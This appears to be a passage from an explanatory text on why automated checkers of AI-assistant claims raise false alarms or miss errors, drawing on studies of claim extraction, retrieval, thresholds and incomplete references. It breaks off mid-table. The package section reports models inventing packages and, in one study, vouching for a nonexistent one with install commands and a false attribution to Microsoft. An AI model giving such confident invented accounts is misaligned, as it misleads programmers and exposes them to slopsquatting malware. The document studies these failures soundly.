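This isn't the probability that Dr Lund won, because the assistant has said that she did, and its claim is stronger evidence if it is usually right about prizes. If 5% of its claims about prizes are false, her absence from a list with 60% coverage raises the probability that this one is false to at most 12%, provided that the list doesn't rule her out in some other way. If 30% are false, the probability can reach 52%. The university would have to check a sample of the assistant's claims about prizes by hand to know which figure is closer.

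## When the entry exists but the checker does not find it

Suppose the assistant wrote "Dr Lund teaches Statistics 201 this spring", and the university's timetable reads "STAT 201, spring term. Lecturer: K. Lund". The timetable supports the claim, and a person would see the match at once. A checker can miss it through a mistake in splitting the answer into claims, restoring their context, working out which person and course the names refer to, retrieving the timetable entry, or judging whether the entry entails the claim. Such mistakes lower r in the formula for suspicion.

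### Splitting the answer and restoring context

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove words that a claim needs to be true. If the assistant writes "Dr Lund will teach a second group if more than 100 students enrol" and the checker extracts only "Dr Lund will teach a second group", the records won't support the claim, even if they contain the full sentence.

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 451 claims that SAFE, an existing checking program, extracted from answers by two language models. Annotators found 12.7% of the claims incomplete. About half of these left out a condition, and 38% left it unclear which person or thing they referred to. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the answer's condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears.

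Pronouns and phrases such as "that year" cause similar trouble. If the answer reads "She won it again the next year", the checker has to turn this into something like "Dr Lund won the teaching prize in 2024". If it gets the year wrong, it will search for a claim the assistant never made.

A claim can also look complete but lack context that matters. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith speaks in favour of government regulation. A program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then reject the claim because it finds that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, even though the original sentence was right.

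Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, a program that uses a language model to extract claims in three stages. It first discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims opinion from the rest. Next, it looks for words or grammar that allow more than one reading. If the surrounding text settles the meaning, Claimify rewrites the sentence accordingly, and if not, it sets the whole sentence aside. Finally, it splits what remains into claims and adds implied context in brackets. A sentence that Claimify sets aside goes unchecked, so a developer shouldn't present it as having passed.

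The researchers compared Claimify with three other programs on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. To measure the effect of missing context, they had a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible. They then searched the web separately for evidence on the original and the rewritten claim, and compared the verdicts. The last two columns show how often the verdicts differed when the evidence came from Google.

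| Program | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details captured | Supported only with full context | Supported only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 5.9% | 7.1% |

VeriScore's claims almost always followed from the answer, but they omitted 44% of the verifiable details, so a checker using them would never examine those details. DnD captured the most details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer. If a checker flags one of those claims, the error may have come from the extraction and not from the assistant.

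Missing context caused errors in both directions. Around 5% of claims appeared unsupported although their fuller versions had support, and around 7% appeared supported although their fuller versions had none. Some of the 7% may arise only because a longer claim is harder to support.

### Different names for the same thing

In the four-teacher example, Reiter's conclusion that c and d do not teach student B holds only if the four names refer to four different people. If "c" were another name for b, the conclusion would be false, because b teaches B. The assumption that different names refer to different things is called the unique name assumption.

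A database can satisfy this assumption by giving every person a staff number and every course a code. The assumption fails in free text, where "K. Lund", "Karin Lund" and "the head of statistics" may all be the same person. OWL, a standard language for describing the things in a subject area and their relations, therefore doesn't make the assumption. Its users can state that two names refer to the same thing or to different things.

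Wrongly relying on the assumption can also produce a false contradiction, which is worse than hiding an entry. Suppose a record gives someone's birthplace as St Petersburg and the assistant writes "Leningrad", the city's name for most of the twentieth century. A person has only one birthplace, so a checker that treats the two names as different cities will report a contradiction.

The usual remedy is entity linking, in which a program decides which knowledge base entry each name refers to. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) links the names in an answer to Wikidata entries and compares the answer's facts with the facts recorded there. Haskins and Adams tested the method on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It caught more of the inaccurate sentences than the two methods they compared it with, but a smaller share of its flags were right. They suspect that their program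 often could not retrieve obscure people and things from Wikidata, so it flagged true statements about them.

Quantities can have aliases too. A 90-minute lecture can be described as lasting an hour and a half, and a course with 197 students as having "about 200". *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems in finance, points out that a checker's designer must define how far two numbers may differ. A tolerance of 2% would accept 200 students for 197, but if applied to course numbers, it would also accept Statistics 204 for Statistics 201.

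### Retrieving the entry

Even after the checker has identified Dr Lund, a search for "teaches" may miss an entry that says "lecturer". Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 128 claims, knowing that the evidence was there. A search that matched only words retrieved complete evidence for 86 claims, while one that also compared meanings retrieved it for 111.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had several programs find the passages that supported answers to questions about research papers, and measured how much shared wording mattered. A word-based search ranked the right passage first 88% of the time when the answer shared much of its vocabulary with the passage, but only 31% of the time in the quarter of cases with the least shared vocabulary. A language model from Google's Gemma family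 did equally well when the wording was similar, and reached 53% in that quarter.

These figures concern finding a passage, not judging it. One could test a judge's robustness to paraphrase by rewording claims it has passed, without changing their meaning, and counting how many it then flags, but neither study did this.

Sometimes the assistant finds the entry but the checker never receives it. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an AI system for research groups whose developers checked each claim against a log of retrieved passages. At first the log left out passages from some stages of the search, and the system appeared to ground its answers no better than a simpler one. Once the log was complete, 63% of the full system's claims were supported, compared with 29% for the simpler system, which used the same underlying model.

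### Ways of comparing a claim with an entry

The strictest method accepts a triple only if the knowledge base contains exactly the same one. When checking (Lund, teaches, Statistics 201), it misses the entry (Lund, is lecturer for, Statistics 201) unless someone has recorded that the two relations mean the same thing, so most of its errors are false alarms.

Word overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, does not depend on word order, but synonyms lower the score and an added "not" barely changes it. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, word overlap with a cutoff tuned on other examples mainly missed errors.

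Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of meaning, so it rates "teaches" and "is lecturer for" as similar. Haskins and Adams use it to group differently worded labels, such as "Paris" and "capital of France". The typical error is to treat two statements about the same subject as equivalent. For example, "Dr Lund teaches Statistics 201" may score as very similar to "Dr Lund teaches Statistics 301".

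Entailment models estimate whether the entry implies the claim. This is the right test for support, but the models tend to reject claims that add a detail or require a further inference. Language models used as judges can make such inferences and follow instructions about what to accept, but they differ in how they interpret the same instructions.

Sansford and colleagues' *GraphEval* combines triples with an entailment model. To build the triples, a language model first lists the people, places and other things that an answer mentions. It then gives a single label to expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "she" and "Dr Lund", and finally writes out the relations between the things it listed. Its instructions are to keep information together if splitting it could change the meaning. For example, a comparison between the numbers of coronavirus cases in Italy and China stays in one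 triple.

GraphEval leaves the reference as ordinary text. An entailment model compares each triple with that text and estimates the probability that the triple is inconsistent with it. If any triple scores above 0.5, GraphEval labels the whole answer inconsistent and returns the triples that scored above 0.5.

Entailment models often label a claim "neutral" when the text neither implies nor contradicts it. GraphEval has no neutral outcome. The GraphEval paper describes failing triples as "not grounded in the context", so a neutral triple should fail along with a contradicted one.

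Testing triples separately helped with longer texts. Across three sets of news summaries and three entailment models, it raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, by 6.2 points. It made little difference for summaries that averaged 18 words. But each additional triple in an answer adds another chance of a false alarm. If the model wrongly fails 5% of supported triples, and these mistakes are independent, an answer with ten supported triples passes only 60% of the time.

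Some claims need more than one entry to support them. Suppose the timetable lists Statistics 201 in room 2.10, and the room directory lists room 2.10 in the east wing. It takes both entries to show that Statistics 201 meets in the east wing. The judge in *MuninAI* reads one passage at a time, so it would probably find no support for such a claim.

Calculations cause the same problem. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested RAGAS, a tool that measures what share of an answer's claims the supplied text supports. RAGAS counted arithmetic on the supplied figures as unsupported, along with advice and the statement "I don't have that information". It gave all 20 responses less than full marks, including five in which the author had found no unsupported claims.

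### Complete evidence and no verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues designed their study to separate failures of search from failures of judgement. They took 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. A 9-billion-parameter language model judged each claim under two conditions.

In the easy condition, the collections contained only evidence that human annotators had selected. The two Wikipedia collections had 46 and 52 passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own small collection. A single search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, including 56 for which the judge had complete evidence.

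The most common of these errors was the one already described, in which the system returned "not enough information" for a claim that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. In 15 of the 33 such cases, the judge itself declined to decide:

- In five cases, it would not draw an inference that the annotators had accepted. For example, a passage that called a film science fiction did not, for the judge, refute the claim that it was a horror film.
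- In four cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated source, but the judge did not accept this as a refutation.
- Four claims required a calculation or an assessment, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage.
- Two claims used the odd phrase "started living" for someone's birth, which the judge did not match with the birth date in the passage.

Automatic rules overturned 18 verdicts. Eight were overturned by a rule that looks for words such as "said" and "declared", then requires evidence of who made the statement and when. The rule was also triggered by the word "states" in a claim about revenue that goes to states. In five cases, the judge's reasoning was that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported", and a rule caught the inconsistency. In two others, two passages together supported the claim, but the judge marked each as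 partial support and the rule required a single passage that was sufficient on its own.

Anthropic's Claude proposed the finer categories, and nobody validated them independently. The split between 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts comes directly from the saved replies.

These 33 verdicts came from errors of judgement, not gaps in the reference. The annotators had labelled only seven of the claims as supported and the other 26 as refuted. Flagging those 26 would have been justified, but "not enough information" was too mild a verdict. A reader who took it to mean that nobody had recorded the fact would have missed evidence that the claim was false.

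A larger judge did not solve the problem. The researchers gave ten models the same evidence for each claim, and every model returned "not enough information" for some claims labelled supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter model did this least often, for 17 claims out of 215, and the highest count was 82. However, nobody confirmed that the evidence in this test was complete.

In the second condition, the system searched all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, large archives of web pages. Errors on claims that had evidence rose from 62 to 90, but the judge had complete evidence in only 20 of these cases. In 68, some of the evidence was missing from the collection, or the system had failed to retrieve it or select it for the judge. (For AVeriTeC, "complete" means only that the judge saw part of every page the annotators cited.) An unexpected "not found" is therefore a reason to re-examine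 the judgement if the source is a short handbook, or to search again if it is a large archive.

Asking the same judge again can also change the result. When the researchers reran the easy condition with identical requests, the judge changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims.

### When a checker matches too loosely

A checker that accepts more rewordings will also accept more claims that the entry does not support. If the timetable lists Dr Lund for Statistics 201, a loose checker might accept "Dr Lund teaches Statistics 301" or "Dr Lund does not teach Statistics 201".

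Numbers are a particular problem because a figure can appear in the source but refer to something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined figures in papers written by AI research agents. In its samples, 53 figures were not supported by the agents' files, but 47 of them appeared in those files and belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only looked for the number would have passed all 47. Similarly, *Replayable Financial Agents* notes that finding the right account and the right numbers doesn't establish whether the account is above or below its limit.

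A checker can support a true claim with evidence about someone else who shares a name with its subject. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A program shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", and the search finds a John Miller who designs buildings, so the checker passes the claim but cites a passage about the wrong man.

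Word overlap is especially weak at separating support from refutation. Goo and colleagues compared scientific claims with passages that supported or refuted them, and found that both kinds of passage shared almost the same small proportion of words with the claim. A model trained to judge support gave the supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and the refuting ones 0.50.

Having more text on the right subject may also make a judge too ready to decide. In Pavlíček and colleagues' study, 65 Wikipedia claims were labeled "not enough information". The system agreed with this label on 49 of them in the easy condition, but on only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. It called nearly all the rest supported or refuted. The researchers did not check whether the larger collection justified any of those verdicts.

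### Choosing a threshold

Methods that return a score need a threshold below which the checker flags a claim. For example, a checker might score each claim by the share of its words that appear in the entry "Dr Lund is the lecturer for Statistics 201". Here, the checker raises a false alarm when it flags a claim that the entry supports, and misses an error when it passes a claim that the entry doesn't support.

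| Claim | Does the entry support it? | Words in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lund teaches Statistics 201 | Yes | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Statistics 201 has Dr Lund as its teacher | Yes | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Dr Lund is not the lecturer for Statistics 201 | No | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Dr Lund is the lecturer for Statistics 301 | No | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Dr Lund won the 2023 teaching prize | No | 3 of 7 (43%) |

With a threshold of 90%, the checker flags everything, which gives two false alarms and no missed errors. At 60%, it passes one supported claim but also the negated claim and the wrong course number, leaving one false alarm and two missed errors. At 45%, it passes both supported claims but still misses the same two errors. No threshold separates the supported claims from the others, because the two worst errors have the highest scores.

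The same choice arises with better methods. Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages. People had labelled each pair for whether the passage supported the claim.

| Checker | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge support | 10% | 46% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a literature assistant | 50% | 8% |
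| GPT-4o as a judge | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 75% | 3% |

AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, so their differences in the table come mostly from their different thresholds for counting a claim as supported.

A strict checker catches more unsupported claims, but its flags are weaker evidence because it also flags more supported ones. DeBERTa flagged 97% of unsupported claims and 75% of supported ones, so its flag multiplies the odds that a claim is unsupported by only about 1.3. AttrScore flagged 54% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones, so its flag multiplies those odds by 5.4.

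The choice of checker also changes how reliable an assistant appears to be. On the same set of AI-written answers, different checkers counted from about 3% to about 18% of citations as unsupported. They also flagged different citations. Of those that one checker flagged, another accepted between 60% and 80%.

Two checkers can also find support for similar shares of claims while disagreeing about which claims are supported. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two checkers found support for 51% and 52% of 9,226 claims but agreed on only 75% of the individual verdicts.

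Human reviewers tend to confirm "supported" verdicts more often than "unsupported" ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an audit of 300 claims that VeriScore had checked. When the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

A threshold that works on one set of claims can fail on another. Haskins and Adams got their best results with a threshold of 0.15 on one collection of summaries and 0.5 on another. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using passages from elsewhere in the same paper as examples of missing support. The same threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported, where the passage was on the right topic. They recommend setting the threshold with errors from the system that will be in use, which restores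 the catch rate but gives reviewers more supported claims to read.

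## What references leave out

Even a perfect search can find only what the reference contains. Some registers contain every item of their kind because an item has to be entered before anyone can use it. An encyclopedia or a patient's notes contain only what someone had the time and a reason to write down, so a "not found" result is a much weaker warning sign there than in a complete register.

### Software packages

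Programmers rarely write all their own code, and instead install packages of code that other people have published. Most Python packages come from a public register called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. The command "pip install" followed by a name downloads the package PyPI lists under that name. Unless the programmer has set up a private source, the command can't install a name that PyPI doesn't list, so PyPI is by definition a complete list of the names that the command can install by default.

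Language models that write code often recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and compared the recommended packages with the full lists of names on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages on neither list. This rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

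In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist.

A checker can raise false alarms even when the register is complete, because its copy may be out of date. Churilov first used lists from 2025, then looked up 2,464 of the missing names on the live registers, using two methods on each of two days. Of these names, 161 belonged to packages that had existed when the models named them. Churilov could not settle another 21, and the models had invented the remaining 2,282 (93%).

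Before that check, Churilov had removed names that were never package names. Python code that uses the package PyYAML, for example, contains the line "import yaml", so a checker may look up "yaml" instead of "PyYAML". For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, such import names accounted for 189 of 1,394 apparent inventions. Together, the corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

Python also comes with a standard library of modules that nobody needs to install. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that treating these modules as missing packages raised the measured rate of package invention from 24.7% to 32.3%, averaged over the models tested. Their absence from PyPI isn't a gap, because PyPI isn't meant to list everything Python code can import.

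A package register is also complete only for its own language. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages. If a name is missing from PyPI, it is almost certainly not a Python package, but a package with that name may still exist elsewhere.

### Invented names that later become real

Finding a package name on PyPI or npm does not show that the model was right to recommend it. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. This allows what security researchers call slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes malicious code under names that models tend to invent and waits for programmers to follow a model's advice.

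The attack is practical because models often invent the same package names repeatedly. When Spracklen and colleagues ran the same prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so asking a second model whether a package exists is a poor substitute for looking it up.

Models can also make an invented package look trustworthy. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models accepted a request for help with a package that doesn't exist. One supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. In another case, a model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gave the reader less reason to check it.

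Such names seldom become real entries. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 appeared on the registers within about six months. At least one had carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them, so others may have been harmless or reserved by researchers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registers removed them.

A checker that accepts every registered name would pass the 25 new entries. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider a full register a poor defence against attack. They think a list of packages known to be good would work better, but someone would have to keep it up to date. Such a list would also leave out many legitimate packages, so a package's absence from it would be weaker evidence that the package doesn't exist.

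### References to research papers

No single index lists every research paper, so a checker has to search several and allow that a paper missing from all of them may still exist.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 69 passages from biomedical papers. Each passage had one reference removed, and the models had to supply it. The paper classed 55.4% of the 24,518 responses as fabricated because their titles had no match in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. None of the models could search the web, so assistants that can may do better.

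The researchers in this study called a reference "fabricated" if it was missing from all four indexes, so they were inferring that it was invented from its absence. Using several indexes made that inference safer. They found 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature through OpenAlex, many of which a search of PubMed alone would probably have missed.

The same inference is much weaker for references in published papers, because most of those references are real. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search, in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, found no match for 4.9%. Most of the failures they examined were non-academic sources or titles the program had misread. Excluding references unlikely to be academic reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%, and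 rereading the titles reduced it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some references went unmatched even before language models came into wide use, and that share stayed fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated it as the rate of false alarms and counted only the later increase as invented references. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in law and the social sciences. They estimate that 2025 papers in the four collections they studied contain about 147,000 invented references.

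This method estimates the share of real items that a checker fails to find. The suspicion formula requires this share, which is usually hard to measure. The method works because the researchers had papers written before any language model could have invented the references. It cannot identify which unmatched references are invented.

The chance that an unmatched reference is invented depends on where the reference came from. Suppose a search fails to match 5% of real references and all invented ones. If 0.4% of the references in a set of published papers are invented, only about 7% of the unmatched ones are invented. A better search that misses 1.5% of real references raises this to 21%. But if a model supplied the references from memory and 55% of them are invented, 96% of the unmatched ones are invented, even with the search that misses 5% of real references.

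Public tools for checking references have much higher false-alarm rates than this. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, using three documents with 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones. The problems included wrong authors and identifiers as well as works that could not be found. The table's last column shows how much a flag multiplies the odds that a reference is problematic.

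| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Effect of a flag on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | × 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | × 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | × 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | × 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | × 1.9 |

HalRef flagged sound references about as often as problematic ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. The sample is small, and HalRef is designed for papers in one conference format. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to gaps in the databases and partly to mistakes in reading references from PDF files.

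In a 2026 audit of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and others called a reference fabricated only if its title was missing from the major indexes and its identifier belonged to a work that did not match the citation. The second condition should exclude most real works that are merely unindexed, because their identifiers would seldom lead to a different work. According to Badalova and Mayr, the audit found 4,046 fabricated references. About one paper in 2,828 contained one in 2023, compared with about one in 277 in early 2026.

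A reference can be faulty even when its title appears in an index. When the models in the study by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper with a working identifier, they listed the authors correctly only 52% of the time. They usually got the first author right and invented the others.

Invented works are also entering the indexes. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Their method accepted a reference if several papers had cited a work with the same title, so it would accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

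### Court decisions

A citation to a court decision usually includes its location in a published series. For example, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 US 644, begins on page 644 of volume 576 of the United States Reports. If an assistant gives this location for a different case, the checker can return "contradicted" instead of "not found".

For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), researchers had language models write legal documents containing over 8,000 case citations, then checked the citations in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the cited location. By this test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

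How much a missing case counts against a citation depends on the database. Free Law Project (2024) offers a tool that looks up citations in a collection of nearly ten million, but Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* warns that free American databases are incomplete. Many decisions are available only through Westlaw or Lexis, and some are in neither. People who represent themselves in court often cannot afford these services, so they are the most likely to get false alarms. In Canada, the free database CanLII contains most court decisions, so a missing entry there is stronger evidence against a citation.

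A real case can also be hard to find because of a small mistake in the citation. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* notes that typing errors are common in legal writing and usually affect one name or number. If a reader finds nothing at all about the case, it is more likely to have been invented. It therefore makes sense to search for the parties and the location separately before drawing a conclusion.

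Courts now often face AI hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving them, including 1,264 from 2026.

### Encyclopedias

A fact can be true without appearing in an encyclopedia. Editors decide which subjects deserve an article and which details to include, and both decisions leave gaps.

The *LLMpedia* project shows how large those gaps are for subjects that a language model generates. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it linked to, and so on until there were about a million articles. Of 1,000 chosen at random, only 567 had a counterpart in Wikipedia. The figures given earlier (68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% not settled) come from those 567.

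The results changed as the subjects got further from Bush. The last three columns of the table cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article.

| Steps from Bush | Subjects sampled | Subjects in Wikipedia | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 200 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
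| 4 | 200 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 200 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the low share of supported claims is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". In their view, Wikipedia contains support for fewer of the model's true statements about obscure subjects, but the model does not make more false statements about them.

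Coverage is surely part of the explanation, since the share of subjects with an article fell at every step after the first. But the low number of refuted claims does not show that the unsettled ones are true.

Of 100 claims from the sixth step, 56 are supported, one is refuted and 43 are not settled. If Wikipedia settles false claims as often as true ones, fewer than two of the 100 are false, and nearly all of the 43 are true. But if it contradicts only one false claim in 15, there are 15 false claims, and 14 of them are among the 43, making about a third of the unsettled claims false. The table is compatible with both possibilities. The second is realistic for claims about influences, friendships or minor prizes, which Wikipedia seldom contradicts even when a model has invented them.

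Other results from the same project suggest that coverage is not the whole explanation. Among the claims that Wikipedia settled, the share refuted rose from 1.3% at the second step to 3.5% at the sixth. Saeed and Razniewski regard this kind of change as marginal, and it may be noise, since a human reviewer agreed with only 82% of a sample of "refuted" verdicts. But we would expect such a rise if the model made more mistakes about obscure subjects.

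On 1,000 subjects that three models had all written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Gaps in Wikipedia alone can't explain the difference, because both models' claims were checked against the same articles. Llama may have included more true but obscure details. However, among the claims that Wikipedia either supported or refuted, it refuted 4.8% of Llama's and 1.5% of GPT-5-mini's, so some of Llama's extra unsupported claims were probably false.

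The way a model writes also affects the result, even when Wikipedia's coverage stays the same. In a test on 500 articles, when GPT-5-mini first wrote a fact sheet about its subject, unsettled claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4% and refuted claims from 4.5% to 3.6%. When it reasoned for longer, the rates rose to 7.3% and 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to extra speculative detail.

The retrieval method also adds to the unsettled share. The checker read only one article per subject, so it would miss a fact about an engineer that appears in the article on her company but not in her own. The 30.5% is therefore the share of claims that single articles could not settle, and searching the whole encyclopedia would confirm or refute some of them.

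Even Wikipedia's best-maintained articles neither support nor refute many claims. When GPT-5-mini wrote on 1,000 of the most-edited subjects, Wikipedia left 13.3% of the model's claims unresolved and refuted 0.8%. A detail missing from one of these articles is more suspicious than one missing from a three-sentence article about a village, but its absence is still far from a refutation.

### People and places with fewer entries

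Saeed and Razniewski point to documented evidence that Wikipedia favours Western subjects, has a gender bias and under-represents the Global South. Their own results fit this pattern. They had DeepSeek-V3 write about the American civil rights movement and about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia had articles on 83% of the subjects for the first topic and 70% for the second. It neither confirmed nor refuted 17.4% of the claims about civil rights and 24.8% of those about Dutch colonisation, and it refuted 2.3% of the claims on each topic.

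The reference is weaker on colonial Southeast Asia, so the figures can't show whether the model was also less accurate there. Counting every unsupported claim as an error would make the model look much less accurate on the subject, which may be partly true.

Citation indexes have similar gaps. Zhao and colleagues name non-English journals and media outlets among the sources that cause false alarms, and say their own method may also fail on works from niche venues. A researcher who cites local journals could therefore receive more flags than one who cites only large international ones, even if every reference is real.

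If an encyclopedia contains 90% of the true claims an assistant makes about European politicians and 50% of those about Indonesian ones, a missing entry can multiply the odds that a claim is wrong by up to 10 for the Europeans but only up to 2 for the Indonesians. Showing readers the same flag for both would make them too suspicious of claims about Indonesian politicians, unless the assistant also makes more errors about them.

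### Looking up unsettled claims elsewhere

Looking for unsettled claims in other sources is the direct way to find out how many are true. Early checking methods differed in how widely they searched. FActScore, from 2023, marked each claim as supported or not supported by Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia lacked counted against the model. SAFE, from 2024, searched Google instead, so it could find true claims in more sources.

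Saeed and Razniewski made a second check of this kind. For the 433 subjects in their random sample that had no Wikipedia article, they searched 133 vetted websites, including those of other encyclopedias, government bodies, journals and news agencies. They found usable pages for 311 of them. These pages supported 57.6% of the claims about those subjects, refuted 0.6% and did not settle 41.8%.

About 41% of the claims about subjects missing from Wikipedia would have support elsewhere even if every claim about the other 122 subjects were false. A subject's absence from Wikipedia is therefore a poor reason to reject what a model writes about it. But the check used at most three pages per subject and left many claims unresolved. It also covered only subjects that Wikipedia omits, so it does not directly estimate how many of the claims that existing articles left unsettled were true.

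A better test would have people research a random sample of the unsettled claims until they could call each one true or false. Churilov could do something close to this for package names, because a live registry gives a definite answer at once. But there may be no source that settles where a minor official went to school.

Many studies avoid the problem by assuming the reference is complete. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) counts a claim in a biography as factual only if it follows from the subject's Wikipedia page, and explicitly assumes that the page contains all relevant information. By this measure, only 29.6% of the claims by a small model, Mistral-7B, were factual before further training. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the remaining claims may have been correct but missing from the page.

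Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, criticise this assumption in systems that rely on structured knowledge bases. They propose consulting several sources and telling users when a claim cannot be verified, though they have not yet built or tested the full system.

### Patient records

Zhao and colleagues observe that there is no equivalent of a citation index for factual claims in clinical notes. The nearest reference is usually the patient's own record, which contains what staff asked about, noticed and wrote down.

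An assistant might draft a hospital discharge letter that mentions three things that are not in the patient's record: a dose of antibiotics on Tuesday, an allergy to penicillin and a blood-pressure tablet that the patient stopped taking at home last month.

If nurses on the ward must sign for every dose, the missing signature is strong evidence that nobody gave the antibiotic. The allergy claim is harder to judge. An entry reading "no known allergies" would contradict it, but an empty field may only mean that nobody asked. The change at home would appear in the record only if the patient mentioned it and someone wrote it down, so it could easily be missing even if it happened.

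How the assistant could have learned the fact also matters. An assistant may have learned something about a public figure in training that the reference omits, but it is very unlikely to have learned about this patient's tablets that way. If it had only the record, it had no way to learn that the patient had stopped taking them, so the claim is a guess or a misreading, even if it happens to be true.

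The suspicion formula allows for incomplete records because coverage concerns only the assistant's own true claims. If the assistant has no other source of information, coverage can be close to 100% even if the record omits most of what is true about the patient. A missing entry is then a strong warning, provided that the checker recognises reasonable inferences from the record.

An assistant that listens to the consultation may have heard the patient mention the tablets before anyone updated the record, so its claim could well be correct. The checker should compare the claim with a transcript of the conversation as well as with the record.

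## When the reference is out of date

If the patient's record in the last example still lists the blood-pressure tablet after the patient has stopped taking it, the record is a stale reference, meaning that it was correct when staff wrote it but no longer is. It now contains a false statement as well as missing a true one. A discharge letter that wrongly lists the tablet as current would pass the check, and a correct letter that lists it as stopped would look wrong.

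### Old and new claims, old and new references

The university's room directory can fail in both of these ways. Suppose Dr Lund was in room 4.12 last September, when staff updated the directory, and moved to room 5.07 in January.

| The assistant's claim | Checked against the September directory | Checked against a directory updated after the move |
|---|---|---|
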